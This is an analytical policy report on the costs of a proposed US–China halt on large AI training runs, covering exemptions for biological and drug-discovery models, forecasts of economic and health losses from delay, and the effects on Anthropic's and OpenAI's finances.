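Confidentiality would be a serious concern for medical and drug companies. Scher and colleagues anticipate this by having the technical body log access to data, guard against copying, and forbid inspectors to take data or storage devices away. But the technical body must also give the American and Chinese governments everything it learns that is relevant to compliance, without filtering it. Drug companies are used to showing trial results to regulators, but showing a rival country's officials the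 code and data behind an unreleased product is a bigger risk. Hospitals that supply patient records might also refuse to take part.

The list of approved techniques could slow research more than the paperwork does, because designers of narrow systems often invent new methods. For example, the designers of Evo 2 needed a model that could process up to a million nucleotides at once, so they combined attention, the central mechanism in most language models, with operations called convolutions that need less computation. Asimov Press reports that this made the model more efficient.

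Under the draft agreement, the technical body would have to approve that design before anyone could train a large genome model with it. The body would have reason to hesitate, because a method that processes long DNA sequences with less computation might do the same for long texts, and Article VIII restricts methods that dramatically reduce the computation needed for general-purpose AI. Even if a method has so far helped only biology, biologists could wait a long time for someone to establish that it has no other uses.

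### An example from drug discovery

Suppose a company wants to train a model to predict which small molecules will bind to a protein and how strongly. It plans a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP, using public protein structures and its own unpublished laboratory results. At 35 percent of the chips' peak speed, the run would take about 400,000 H100-hours, or 33 days on 512 H100s. That is nearly five times the chip-hours of OpenFold3-preview 2. Epoch AI estimates that a 10^24 FLOP run costs in the high millions of dollars, so the computing for this run might cost around $4 million.

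The planned run is half the size at which the ban begins, so the company needs approval but not an exemption. It could first compare designs in pilot runs below 10^22 FLOP, each up to 2 percent the size of the final run, without telling anyone. For the full run, it would have to use a declared data centre. Training on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that can stay undeclared, would take almost three years and still need approval.

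The company then submits its code and data and waits. If it has reserved the 512 chips, each month of waiting uses up about 370,000 chip-hours, which costs nearly as much as the run itself. A sensible company would reserve chips only after approval, and would lose time instead. If the technical body had granted a carve-out for drug discovery, the inspectors would start by presuming approval, and the wait could be short.

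To save money, the company might want to continue training an existing protein or genome model instead of starting from scratch. That would count as post-training, which is limited to 10^23 FLOP, and the company's run is five times that size. It could legally use 5 × 10^23 FLOP to train a new model but not to improve an existing one. Article IV allows carve-outs for runs above the main 10^24 FLOP ceiling but does not mention the post-training limit, so the technical body would have to decide whether it had the power to grant one.

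The post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP would be generous for most biologists. About one in five of the models in Epoch AI's collection adapts an earlier one, most often the protein model ESM-2. The limit would allow a model with 7 billion parameters to train on about 2.4 trillion tokens, roughly three times the 771 billion in ESM3's training data. It would constrain only groups adapting the very largest models. The 40-billion-parameter Evo 2, for example, could train on about 420 billion nucleotides, less than 5 percent of its original training data.

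This company would probably get its model, but later than planned and after showing its data to two governments. A start-up whose only valuable asset is its data might instead train a smaller model, using less than 10^22 FLOP. Inspectors would not record that choice as a refusal, so the official count of rejected runs would understate the burden of requiring permission.

### Too loose or too tight

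Some critics would worry that exemptions let dangerous training continue under a harmless name. A developer could describe a general-purpose model as a medical assistant, train it on textbooks, computer code and most of the internet, and ask for permission to exceed 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors would see the code and data, so they could probably detect a crude attempt. Honest cases would be harder to judge, such as a successor to MAI-DxO whose developer wants a medical product and needs a broadly capable model to make it.

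One possible rule would exempt models trained above 10^24 FLOP only if they learn from neither human language nor computer code. Models of weather, proteins and genomes would usually qualify, but medical chatbots and automated theorem provers would not. Driving and robotics companies would have to stop building on language models or stay below the threshold. The rule would sacrifice some valuable products, but inspectors could check compliance by looking at the training data.

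A halt to large-scale training would not address the misuse of narrow biological tools. The same tools that help design vaccines might help someone design a pathogen, and an exemption for medical technology could cover both uses. Qureshi and colleagues divided the path to a biological attack into seven steps and judged that ESM3, a protein model, could make four of them easier, though they call this judgement subjective. Other researchers they cite think that current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk.

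A FLOP limit is poorly suited to this danger. Qureshi and colleagues are most concerned about the 1.4-billion-parameter version of ESM3, because anyone can download it. They give its training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, but Biohub attributes the total of over 10^24 to the 98-billion-parameter version. By the usual rule of thumb, the small version would take about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP for each pass through its data. Someone could train a similar model near or below the threshold for supervision. If Epoch AI is right that computation is not what limits biological AI, a limit on computation would hinder biologists little, but it would also give the public little protection.

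An earlier American order, analysed in Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, required developers of biological sequence models to report training runs above 10^23 FLOP, a lower threshold than for other models. The coalition could exempt biological models from the training ceiling but attach conditions, such as safety testing or the removal of dangerous viruses from the training data. The developers of Evo 2 and of ESM3's downloadable version have already removed some of that data, but only 3.2 percent of the models in Epoch AI's collection had any documented safeguards. Villalobos and Atanasov's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* notes that the most capable models tend to have more of them. Even after such removal, someone who downloads a model can sometimes restore a missing ability with a little further training, which the draft agreement would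 allow without permission below 10^22 FLOP.

Companies and scientists would have the opposite complaint, that the exemptions are too weak to rely on. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls a threshold of 10^24 FLOP the most cautious option it considers, but warns that it may create unnecessary burdens. The draft agreement adds to those burdens by giving the director-general discretion to change the thresholds immediately if delay would pose a security risk. The change lasts thirty days unless the United States and China agree to keep it. A company planning a driving model over several years could not be sure that training it would still be legal when the time came.

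The vetoes make this worse because Washington could block an exemption for a Chinese driving company, and Beijing could block one for an American company, even if the training run had nothing to do with superintelligence. The two governments might also agree to approve each other's favoured companies. A British or Indian developer couldn't benefit from such a deal, because its government would have no veto to trade. The coalition could reduce this risk by publishing a list of exempt kinds of model and data, and by setting a deadline for inspectors to either approve a run or give a technical reason for refusing it.

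## What does a year of delay cost in income, health and science?

Some of AI's benefits would still arrive after a halt, but later. The cost of this delay is the sum of the output lost each year.

Suppose AI would raise GDP by a further 0.5 percent each year, making output 0.5 percent higher after one year, 1 percent higher after two, and so on. A halt postpones these gains by three years. In the first year, output is 0.5 percent lower than it would have been without the halt. It is 1 percent lower in the second year and 1.5 percent lower in the third. After that, AI adds to growth again, but its gains stay three years behind, so output remains 1.5 percent lower. Over ten years, the losses add up to 13.5 percent of one year's GDP. For the United States, with output of about $30 trillion, that is roughly $4 trillion, with more than three quarters of the loss coming after the halt ends.

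The general formula is:

*loss = g × D × (T − (D − 1)/2)*

Here *g* is AI's yearly boost to output, *D* the length of the delay and *T* the number of years counted. Over a decade, a one-year delay with the same 0.5 percent boost costs 5 percent of one year's GDP, or $1.5 trillion.

Discounting later losses at 3 percent a year lowers the total loss from 13.5 percent to about 11.4 percent. The total would fall much further, to 4.5 percent, if firms made up the lost ground in the three years after the halt. It would also be smaller if existing models could supply part of the growth, since a halt would not postpone that part.

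### Why growth forecasts differ

The loss is proportional to *g*, and published forecasts of *g* range from about a tenth of a percentage point to more than ten points.

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, made the best-known low estimate. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he multiplied the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each task, and concluded that AI would raise total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula that year and got a figure ten times as high. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the inputs to both estimates side by side.

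| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the value produced | 53.5% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years (the product) | 0.66% | 6.8% |

No single input explains the difference. Aghion and Bunel are more optimistic on every line, and the advantages multiply.

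Acemoglu's estimate has hardly changed since. In June 2026 he expected AI to raise productivity by about 0.55 percent and GDP by 1 to 1.5 percent over the decade (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*). GDP rises by more than productivity because firms invest more when investment is more profitable. Acemoglu thinks very large gains would require something close to artificial general intelligence, which he doubts is near. He bases his estimates mostly on what AI could already do by 2024, so a halt that began now would prevent little of the growth he expects.

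The US Congressional Budget Office assumes that firms' adoption of generative AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Columbia Gorge News reports that its former director, Douglas Elmendorf, would now assume a larger boost. In 2023 Briggs and Kodnani, of Goldman Sachs, forecast that AI would add about 1.5 points a year to labour productivity growth.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) combines many of these views in one model. By 2030, GDP is 1.6 percent above a path without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3 percent in the substantial one and 32.4 percent in the extreme one. The extreme scenario assumes that AI can handle half of all tasks, that people use it for 60 percent of that work, and that it more than doubles productivity on the tasks where they use it. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, and the scenarios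 have no probabilities attached.

Economists as a group expect something in between. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 leading economists, along with AI experts and skilled forecasters. The economists expected annual growth of 2.5 percent, while government and private forecasts tend to be closer to 2 percent. Their reasons for not expecting more included slow adoption, an ageing population, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. They gave a 14 percent chance to a scenario in which AI by 2030 outperforms all humans at many tasks and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. Even in that scenario, their median growth forecast was only 3.5 percent. The survey closed in February 2026, before the acceleration in AI research that Amodei describes, so the economists might now give that scenario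 a higher probability.

### Models in which AI replaces most labour

Epoch AI's economic model, described in *GATE* (2025), produces far higher growth. In the model, investment in chips and research gives AI developers more effective computing power, which lets AI take over more tasks. This automation raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more chips.

Growth accelerates because firms can add AI workers as fast as they can build and power chips, whereas the human workforce grows slowly. The main limit on growth is that tasks depend on one another. If AI writes contracts instantly but a person must still negotiate them, negotiation limits the number of deals. Economists call this a Baumol effect.

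Obstacles to growth had less effect in the model than Epoch AI expected. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth may exceed 20 percent a year in the default version of the model once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks. They then added further obstacles, including developers who capture little of the value they create, investors who doubt that full automation is possible, and displaced workers who never find other work. With these added, world output in the model still grew by 12 percent a year once AI had automated 40 percent of tasks.

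Potlogea and Ho do not treat these numbers as forecasts. They consider the default result for 2027, growth of 23 percent, extremely unlikely. GATE also calculates that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, many times what it did invest. The results are high partly because GATE solves for an ideal planner's choices and leaves out slow adoption and the difficulty of building robots. But it also leaves out productivity growth unrelated to AI, and including that would raise the results.

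The disagreement with the surveyed economists is therefore mostly about what happens after AI becomes capable. Even when the economists imagined AI that outperforms people at many tasks, they forecast only 3.5 percent growth, because they expected firms, infrastructure and regulation to adjust slowly.

In GATE, automation spreads in two ways. More training computation increases the range of tasks that AI can do, and more inference increases the number of AI workers available for each of those tasks. A halt would mostly stop the range of tasks from growing. The number of AI workers could still grow, but with diminishing gains as the tasks left to people became the bottleneck.

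### What the forecasts imply for a delay

The table applies the delay formula to forecasts of a roughly steady yearly boost from AI. It counts losses over ten years, assumes the halt postpones all of AI's contribution, and leaves out discounting and any catch-up afterward. Some forecasts are for GDP and others for productivity, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Forecast | AI's boost per year (percentage points) | US loss from a one-year delay | US loss from a three-year delay |
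|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | 0.1 | $0.3 trillion | $0.8 trillion |
| Acemoglu, GDP | 0.1–0.15 | $0.3–0.45 trillion | $0.8–1.2 trillion |
| The example above | 0.5 | $1.5 trillion | $4.1 trillion |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 | $2.0 trillion | $5.5 trillion |
| Briggs and Kodnani | 1.5 | $4.5 trillion | $12.2 trillion |

The scenarios of Korinek and colleagues don't fit in the table because growth speeds up over time. In 2030, AI adds 0.4 percentage points to growth in the modest scenario, 3.4 in the substantial one and 13.4 in the extreme one. For an economy of today's size, a one-year delay in 2030 would cost about $120 billion, $1 trillion or nearly $4 trillion, respectively, in its first year alone.

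Current data can't show which forecast is right. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds that AI has had little effect on national productivity so far, and that the recent pickup in productivity probably has older causes. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, disagrees and sees signs of AI in figures revised upward in early 2026. Settling this disagreement would not help much in choosing between forecasts, because the three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues start from the same 2026 conditions and diverge mostly after 2027.

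### What a tenth of a point is worth

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, has argued that even a slight slowdown is very expensive because progress compounds. He says a single year of growth at 2.1 percent instead of 2 percent is worth about $1 trillion. The figure comes from economist Matt Clancy's *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*.

Clancy starts with US output per person of about $90,000, so an extra 0.1 percent is $90. Growth then returns to 2 percent, but from a slightly higher level, so each American keeps earning about $90 a year more than otherwise. Over the 25 years until the average American retires, and across 340 million people, that comes to $765 billion.

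The rest of the value is in health. American life expectancy has risen about 0.1 years per year for decades. Growth of 2.1 percent is 5 percent faster than growth of 2 percent, so Clancy assumes life expectancy also rises 5 percent faster that year, which gives each person an extra 0.005 years, or 1.8 days. At $282,000 per year of life, the lowest figure the US health department uses, this is worth $479 billion. The total is about $1.2 trillion.

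The arithmetic is correct. Discounting the income at 3 percent would cut it from $765 billion to about $530 billion, but Clancy also got $1.2 trillion from a fuller model that included discounting, population change and benefits to people not yet born. The size of the boost is also realistic for AI, since CBO assumes the same tenth of a point.

For a halt, the most important assumption in Clancy's estimate is that the economy never makes up the lost ground. Clancy compares the economy to a runner who sprints briefly and stays ahead from then on. A halt would be different if developers could work faster afterwards to catch up. If the economy recovered its missing 0.1 percent after five years, the lost income would be $153 billion, a fifth of Clancy's figure.

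Clancy also assumes that everyone shares in the gains from AI, but they might not be shared so widely. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, total labour income in 2030 is only 0.5 percent higher than without AI, while capital income is 81 percent higher. Nearly 18 percent of workers in cognitive occupations are unemployed. A year's delay would cost those workers little and might spare them a year of unemployment, so the fall in GDP would overstate the loss to the average household.

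Krier's argument is also weaker than it seems, because many ordinary policies change growth by a tenth of a percentage point. Economists in the Forecasting Research Institute survey expected a retraining programme to add 0.2 percentage points to growth if AI progressed rapidly. By Clancy's method, one year of that extra growth would be worth more than $2 trillion. A government that accepted a halt could recover some of the loss by adopting such policies, though it could also adopt them without a halt.

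The philosopher Toby Ord raises a more basic objection in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress*. Speeding up progress by a year brings every later improvement a year closer. But if humanity's end comes at a certain stage of development, faster progress also brings that end a year closer, and the only net change is the loss of one year at the present standard of living. If the end came at a fixed date instead, faster progress would be a gain. The objection concerns humanity's whole future, so it leaves Clancy's estimate for the working lives of present-day Americans mostly intact.

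### Driverless cars

Health benefits are harder to forecast than income, but the safety benefits of driverless cars can be measured directly. Kusano and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, compared Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers in the same cities, adjusting for the kinds of roads the taxis use. The taxis had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and 85 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

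The researchers worked for Waymo and had to correct for the many minor human crashes that nobody reports to the police. Insurance claims provide a partial check on their results. In a 2024 study with Waymo, the insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those of human drivers, and found 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injuries. Neither study covers enough driving to measure deaths. American drivers have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so we would expect less than one death even in 56.7 million miles of human driving.

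About 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024. If driverless cars took over another 2 percent of driving each year and prevented 80 percent of the deaths on those miles, a one-year delay would result in about 620 more deaths a year until the industry caught up. US agencies value preventing one expected death at about $10 million, so the loss would be around $6 billion a year.

A halt would cause that whole delay only if expansion depended on the forbidden training. Waymo's software already drives in several cities, and the company could keep adding cars and mapping new areas. Vehicle production, permits and the public's willingness to ride would limit its growth with or without a halt. New training would matter more for driving in snow, in unfamiliar countries or in other companies' cheaper cars with fewer sensors.

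### Drugs found with AI

There is less evidence on AI-discovered drugs. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, counted the molecules that AI-focused biotech companies had taken through trials by the end of 2023. In phase I, which mainly tests safety in a small group, 21 of 24 succeeded, well above the usual rate. In phase II, which tests whether a drug works in patients, 4 of 10 succeeded, about the same rate as for other drugs.

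This pattern suggests that AI has helped chemists design safer molecules with better drug-like properties more than it has helped biologists choose the right cause of a disease to target. But ten trials are too few to be sure. Companies also choose which molecules to test, and some drop a drug for commercial reasons, which makes success hard to define.

The most encouraging single result is for rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal scarring of the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the target protein and design the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air after twelve weeks than at the start, while those on a placebo lost 20 millilitres. The trial was small and short, so larger ones are needed to find out whether patients live longer.

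Another drug, REC-994, shows why that matters. Recursion, a company that uses software to analyse images of cells in its search for treatments, tested the drug in patients with a disease of the brain's blood vessels and reported promising brain scans. The improvement did not last when doctors followed the patients for longer, and Recursion abandoned the drug in 2025.

### Why a better model saves lives slowly

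Finding a molecule is an early step in developing a drug. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade group, studied American drug development from 2011 to 2020 and found that successful drugs took an average of 10.5 years from the start of phase I trials to approval. Only 7.9 percent of drugs that entered phase I were approved.

Much of that time goes to recruiting patients and waiting. To learn whether a drug prevents heart attacks over three years, doctors have to watch patients for three years. The US Food and Drug Administration then aims to decide on a standard new-drug application within ten months of accepting it. The manufacturer must show that it can make every batch to the same standard, and for complex drugs it may need a new factory. Doctors and insurers take more time to adopt the treatment.

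Whether these steps reduce the harm from a halt depends on how they limit progress. If every drug spends ten years in trials, a model that arrives a year late still delays its drugs by a year, and the resulting deaths come a decade later. But if hospitals have room to test only 20 new drugs a year and companies already have 50 waiting, a model that adds another 50 would mostly lengthen the queue. Delaying that model would cause few deaths unless its drugs were better than the ones already waiting.

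Existing models can help treatments get through clinical trials and approval sooner by searching medical records for eligible patients, drafting applications to regulators and looking for signs of harm in trial data. Most of these gains would continue during a halt in training.

Trials can also move fast when the effect is large and the disease is common. Pfizer and BioNTech designed their Covid-19 vaccine in early 2020 and had authorisation by December, after a trial with more than 43,000 volunteers. Infections were so frequent that the difference between vaccine and placebo showed within months. Manufacturing then limited supply, and much of the world waited through 2021 for doses.

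### Could AI cure most diseases within ten years?

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years". In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. If an average drug takes 10.5 years from its first trial to approval, curing most major diseases that soon would require much faster trials. The essay argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and that more effective drugs would need less testing. The Covid-19 vaccines support this argument for infections that spread quickly, but trials would be much harder to speed up for Alzheimer's disease, which develops over decades.

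Jayatunga and colleagues are more cautious. They calculate that if AI-discovered drugs keep their early success rates and do as well as other drugs in the last phase, a drug's chance of succeeding in all its trials would rise from 5–10 percent to 9–18 percent. That would almost double the number of new drugs from the same number of trials.

Clancy's figures can be used to compare the two views. If AI doubled the pace of medical progress, life expectancy would rise by an extra 0.1 years per year, and Americans would lose 34 million years of life for each year of delay. At $282,000 per year of life, that loss is worth $9.6 trillion, or about $7 trillion after discounting if the benefits take ten years to reach patients. A tenfold acceleration, which is roughly what Amodei describes, would raise the loss to about $86 trillion per year of delay before discounting, nearly three times annual US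 output.

Even the lower figure is several times the income loss in most of the forecasts above, so the case against delay depends heavily on medicine. That figure is a generous estimate, because drugs are only one source of longer life, and doubling the success rate in trials would not double the effects of better diet, less smoking or safer roads. The calculation also assumes that researchers never make up the lost year.

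*We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September 2026 essay that proposed pacing, argues that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. Amodei does not conclude that AI should advance as fast as possible, but *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of the benefits people would lose.

### Could existing models make more discoveries?

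AI's most striking scientific results of 2026 have come in mathematics. Carollo and colleagues cite the resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem as a sign that AI is already speeding up research. The problem is whether solutions to the equations that describe fluid flow always stay smooth. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000.

The models behind such a result would still exist during a halt, and mathematicians could try them on thousands of other problems. Mathematics suits this because nobody has to recruit patients or build equipment, and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. Researchers could give each problem more computing time, or have many copies of a model try different approaches. So existing models could probably produce important results for years.

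The returns would fall as researchers used up the problems that existing models can solve. Some of the remaining problems might need ideas that no existing model can find, however long it runs. No one can tell in advance how many do, because models have so often solved problems that earlier models could not. The draft agreement would also forbid some of the most valuable uses, since a model good at mathematics can help design the more efficient training methods that the agreement restricts.

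Laboratory science would lose less in the short run, because the pace of experiments already limits it. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, AI's help with research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.07 percent by 2030 in the modest scenario and 0.61 percent in the extreme one, since someone still has to do the physical work. They call these figures a probable lower bound. The economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI had the most potential to raise growth through research. If they are right, most of the loss from a long halt would come after 2030, when new discoveries would have begun to reach factories and hospitals.

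## What would happen to the leading AI companies' revenues and costs?

The companies that train the largest models would see the effects of a halt in their accounts within months, while patients and workers would feel most of their losses years later.

A frontier developer spends heavily on training a model and earns the money back by selling inference. While its model is the best available for some job, the developer can charge well above the cost of the computation. Rivals then catch up, so the developer trains a better model, paying for it partly from revenue and partly with money from investors who expect the next model to earn more. A halt to training would save the developer one of its largest costs, but it would also remove much of the growth in earnings that its investors had paid for.

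### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic had to publish its accounts to sell shares on the stock market in November 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $16.96 billion for July to September, up from $11.56 billion in the previous quarter and $1.38 billion a year earlier. *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (MarketWatch, 2026) reports that most of this revenue came from customers who pay for each token their software processes, and a smaller part from subscriptions.

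Anthropic's costs grew faster than its revenue. Operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, and a profit of $974 million became an operating loss of $567 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Anthropic mainly blames $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity reserved years ahead, and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' donations. Excluding that charge and share-based pay, it made a profit of 15 cents on each dollar of revenue. Most of the $23.3 billion net loss is an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares.

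Compute is Anthropic's largest expense. It cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter, or 48 cents per dollar of revenue, according to figures in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). If compute caused nearly all of the third-quarter rise in expenses, excluding the donation charge, it cost about $10 billion that quarter.

A halt would stop most training but leave inference running, so the savings would depend on how much of a company's computing budget goes to training. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computation for training and research and $2.7 billion on serving customers, a split of about 60 to 40.

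Training's share has probably fallen since then. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure and had revenue of $16.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). A year earlier, it spent $2.3 billion and had revenue of $1.2 billion. Revenue grew fourteenfold, while compute spending grew less than fourfold. If serving customers still cost the 60 cents per dollar of revenue implied by Epoch AI's 2025 estimate, it would have cost $9.8 billion, more than the entire compute bill. Inference must have come to cost much less per dollar of revenue, but a company with fourteen times the revenue still needs much more of it.

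Smaller developers spend far more on computation for research than on computation for serving customers (inference). Epoch AI's figures for two Chinese companies come from their IPO prospectuses. MiniMax spent $142 million on research computation and $38 million on inference in the first nine months of 2025, with revenue of $53 million. Z.ai spent $183 million on research computation and $9 million on inference in the first half of 2025, with revenue of $27 million. Companies like these would save the most, relative to their size, by not training.

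### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 leaked. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reported them first, and the Financial Times verified them. They show revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion (杨, 2026, *OpenAI财务数据*). Research and development cost $19.18 billion, more than half of all costs.

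OpenAI rented much of its computing power from Microsoft. It paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and development and $6.05 billion for the direct costs of its products, which Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts at about 81 percent of all such costs. Like Anthropic in the same year, OpenAI seems to have spent considerably more on developing models than on running them for customers.

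In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's revenue rose to $10 billion and its adjusted operating loss widened to $10.9 billion, excluding $2.6 billion in share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). The table excludes share-based pay for both companies, as well as Anthropic's donation charge.

| | Anthropic, Q2 2026 | Anthropic, Q3 2026 | OpenAI, Q2 2026 | OpenAI, Q3 2026 |
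|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 144% | 47% | 18% | nearly 50% |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% | −150% | −109% |
| Adjusted operating profit or loss | $2.2 billion | $2.5 billion | −$10.1 billion | −$10.9 billion |

### Costs that stop and costs that continue

If OpenAI had spent nothing on research and development in 2025, its operating loss would have been $1.74 billion instead of $20.92 billion. A halt would not save its whole research and development budget, because OpenAI would still need researchers to update existing models, fix security flaws and improve the software around them, and it might have promised to pay for the chips whether it used them or not.

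Anthropic has about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, Rijo reports. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. The total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in expected compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). OpenAI had told investors that it would spend about $600 billion on infrastructure by 2030, 杨 reports.

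The contracts Forlini describes last between one and twenty years, and some begin only between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic has agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX through 2029, or roughly $35 billion a year if it spreads the full amount evenly. It has also agreed to pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years for data centres for its exclusive use. Each of these bills is large compared with Anthropic's annual revenue of about $68 billion at the third-quarter rate.

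Anthropic's customers have made no comparable promises and can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. A halt that reduced demand would therefore cut Anthropic's revenue faster than its costs. Some contracts excuse a buyer if a new law makes the deal impossible to carry out. But companies could still rent chips and use them for inference during a halt, so suppliers would have a strong case for payment.

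A halt might save Anthropic a lot of money at first. It rents expensive short-term compute because it does not have enough of its own. It could move customers' requests onto the chips it had reserved for training and let the short-term contracts lapse. Those contracts cost $20 billion a year at the third-quarter rate.

A company with chips left over could rent them out, but rents would fall because in a halt every frontier developer would have spare training chips at the same time. If only one developer had spare chips, it could probably find renters, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

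### How much the best model earns

Recent results suggest that revenue depends heavily on having the latest models. OpenAI's growth recovered in the third quarter as demand rose for its newer models and business products, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Anthropic's growth slowed at the same time. Mowshowitz thinks this was partly because users disliked several Claude models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

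OpenAI had also made "aggressive price cuts", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), so we can't tell from one quarter how much of its growth came from better models and how much from lower prices. Nolan reports that Anthropic's price cuts and discounts lowered its revenue by only about $600 million between the two quarters. That is 3.5 percent of third-quarter revenue, so Anthropic seems to have kept most of its price premium while a strong rival undercut it.

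During a halt, no developer could protect its price premium by releasing a much better model. Profits would depend on how fast competitors caught up.

### An income statement before and after a halt

Suppose a company has revenue of $70 billion a year, slightly above Anthropic's third-quarter rate. It spends $20 billion on compute to serve customers, $20 billion on compute for training and research, and $20 billion on staff, sales and everything else. The even split of compute spending is a guess, but the totals are close to what Anthropic's accounts imply, excluding the donation charge.

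Within a year of a halt, customers use the company's models 20 percent more, which takes 20 percent more compute. Short-term contracts for $5 billion of training compute lapse, but the company must keep paying for the other $15 billion. It uses $4 billion of that compute to serve the extra demand and rents out the remaining $11 billion at half its cost. It also cuts staff and other costs by a fifth. The table shows the results if the company must halve its prices and if it can keep them the same.

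| $ billion a year | Before the halt | Prices halve | Prices hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from customers | 70 | 42 | 84 |
| Rent from spare chips | 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Compute for customers | −20 | −24 | −24 |
| Compute for training, or spare | −20 | −11 | −11 |
| Staff, sales and other costs | −20 | −16 | −16 |
| Operating profit | 10 | −3.5 | 38.5 |

The company would earn more than before the halt if its prices fell by less than about a third. It would lose money if they fell by more than about 46 percent.

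Later years would be harder because more of the contracts would take effect. If these contracts added $30 billion a year in compute that the company didn't need, and the company recovered half of that by renting out the chips, its annual profit would be $15 billion lower whether or not prices fell. It would then lose money if prices fell by only 28 percent.

Growth in use could matter as much as price. By September 2026, Anthropic's customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much, based on the net revenue retention in its filing. Much of that growth came with better models, but many firms still use only a small part of what existing models can do. If use tripled during the halt, the company in the example would need all of its training chips and $25 billion of extra compute to serve its customers. Even at half the old price, it would make a profit of $29 billion.

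A halt could still leave the company worse off than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent in the third quarter. Four such quarters would more than quadruple the revenue of the company in the example, to about $327 billion. Growth that fast rarely lasts, but even if revenue would only have doubled without a halt, $84 billion would be a large shortfall, despite a higher profit margin.

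### Why a halt might protect the leaders

A halt could also make the leading models more valuable, because nobody could train replacements. Under the draft agreement, a new company could train a general-purpose model with at most 10^24 FLOP, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would keep models trained with hundreds of times as much. These three companies could keep their models' parameters private and would no longer have to spend billions each year to stay ahead.

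A model that nobody could legally train again would keep its value only while customers had no good alternative, as was the case with New York City's taxi licences. The city limited their number in 1937, and by 2014 a single licence, called a medallion, sold for more than $1 million. Then Uber and Lyft began carrying passengers in cars that needed no medallion, and within a few years the price had fallen by more than 80 percent.

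Anthropic's explanation of its strategy somewhat supports this argument. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company's core business plan is to use AI to speed up the development of better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Mowshowitz also concludes that Anthropic will not adopt most of its proposed pacing unless the whole industry does. A company whose main fear is falling behind has less to lose from a rule that stops everyone. But the draft agreement would still prevent the growth the plan was supposed to produce.

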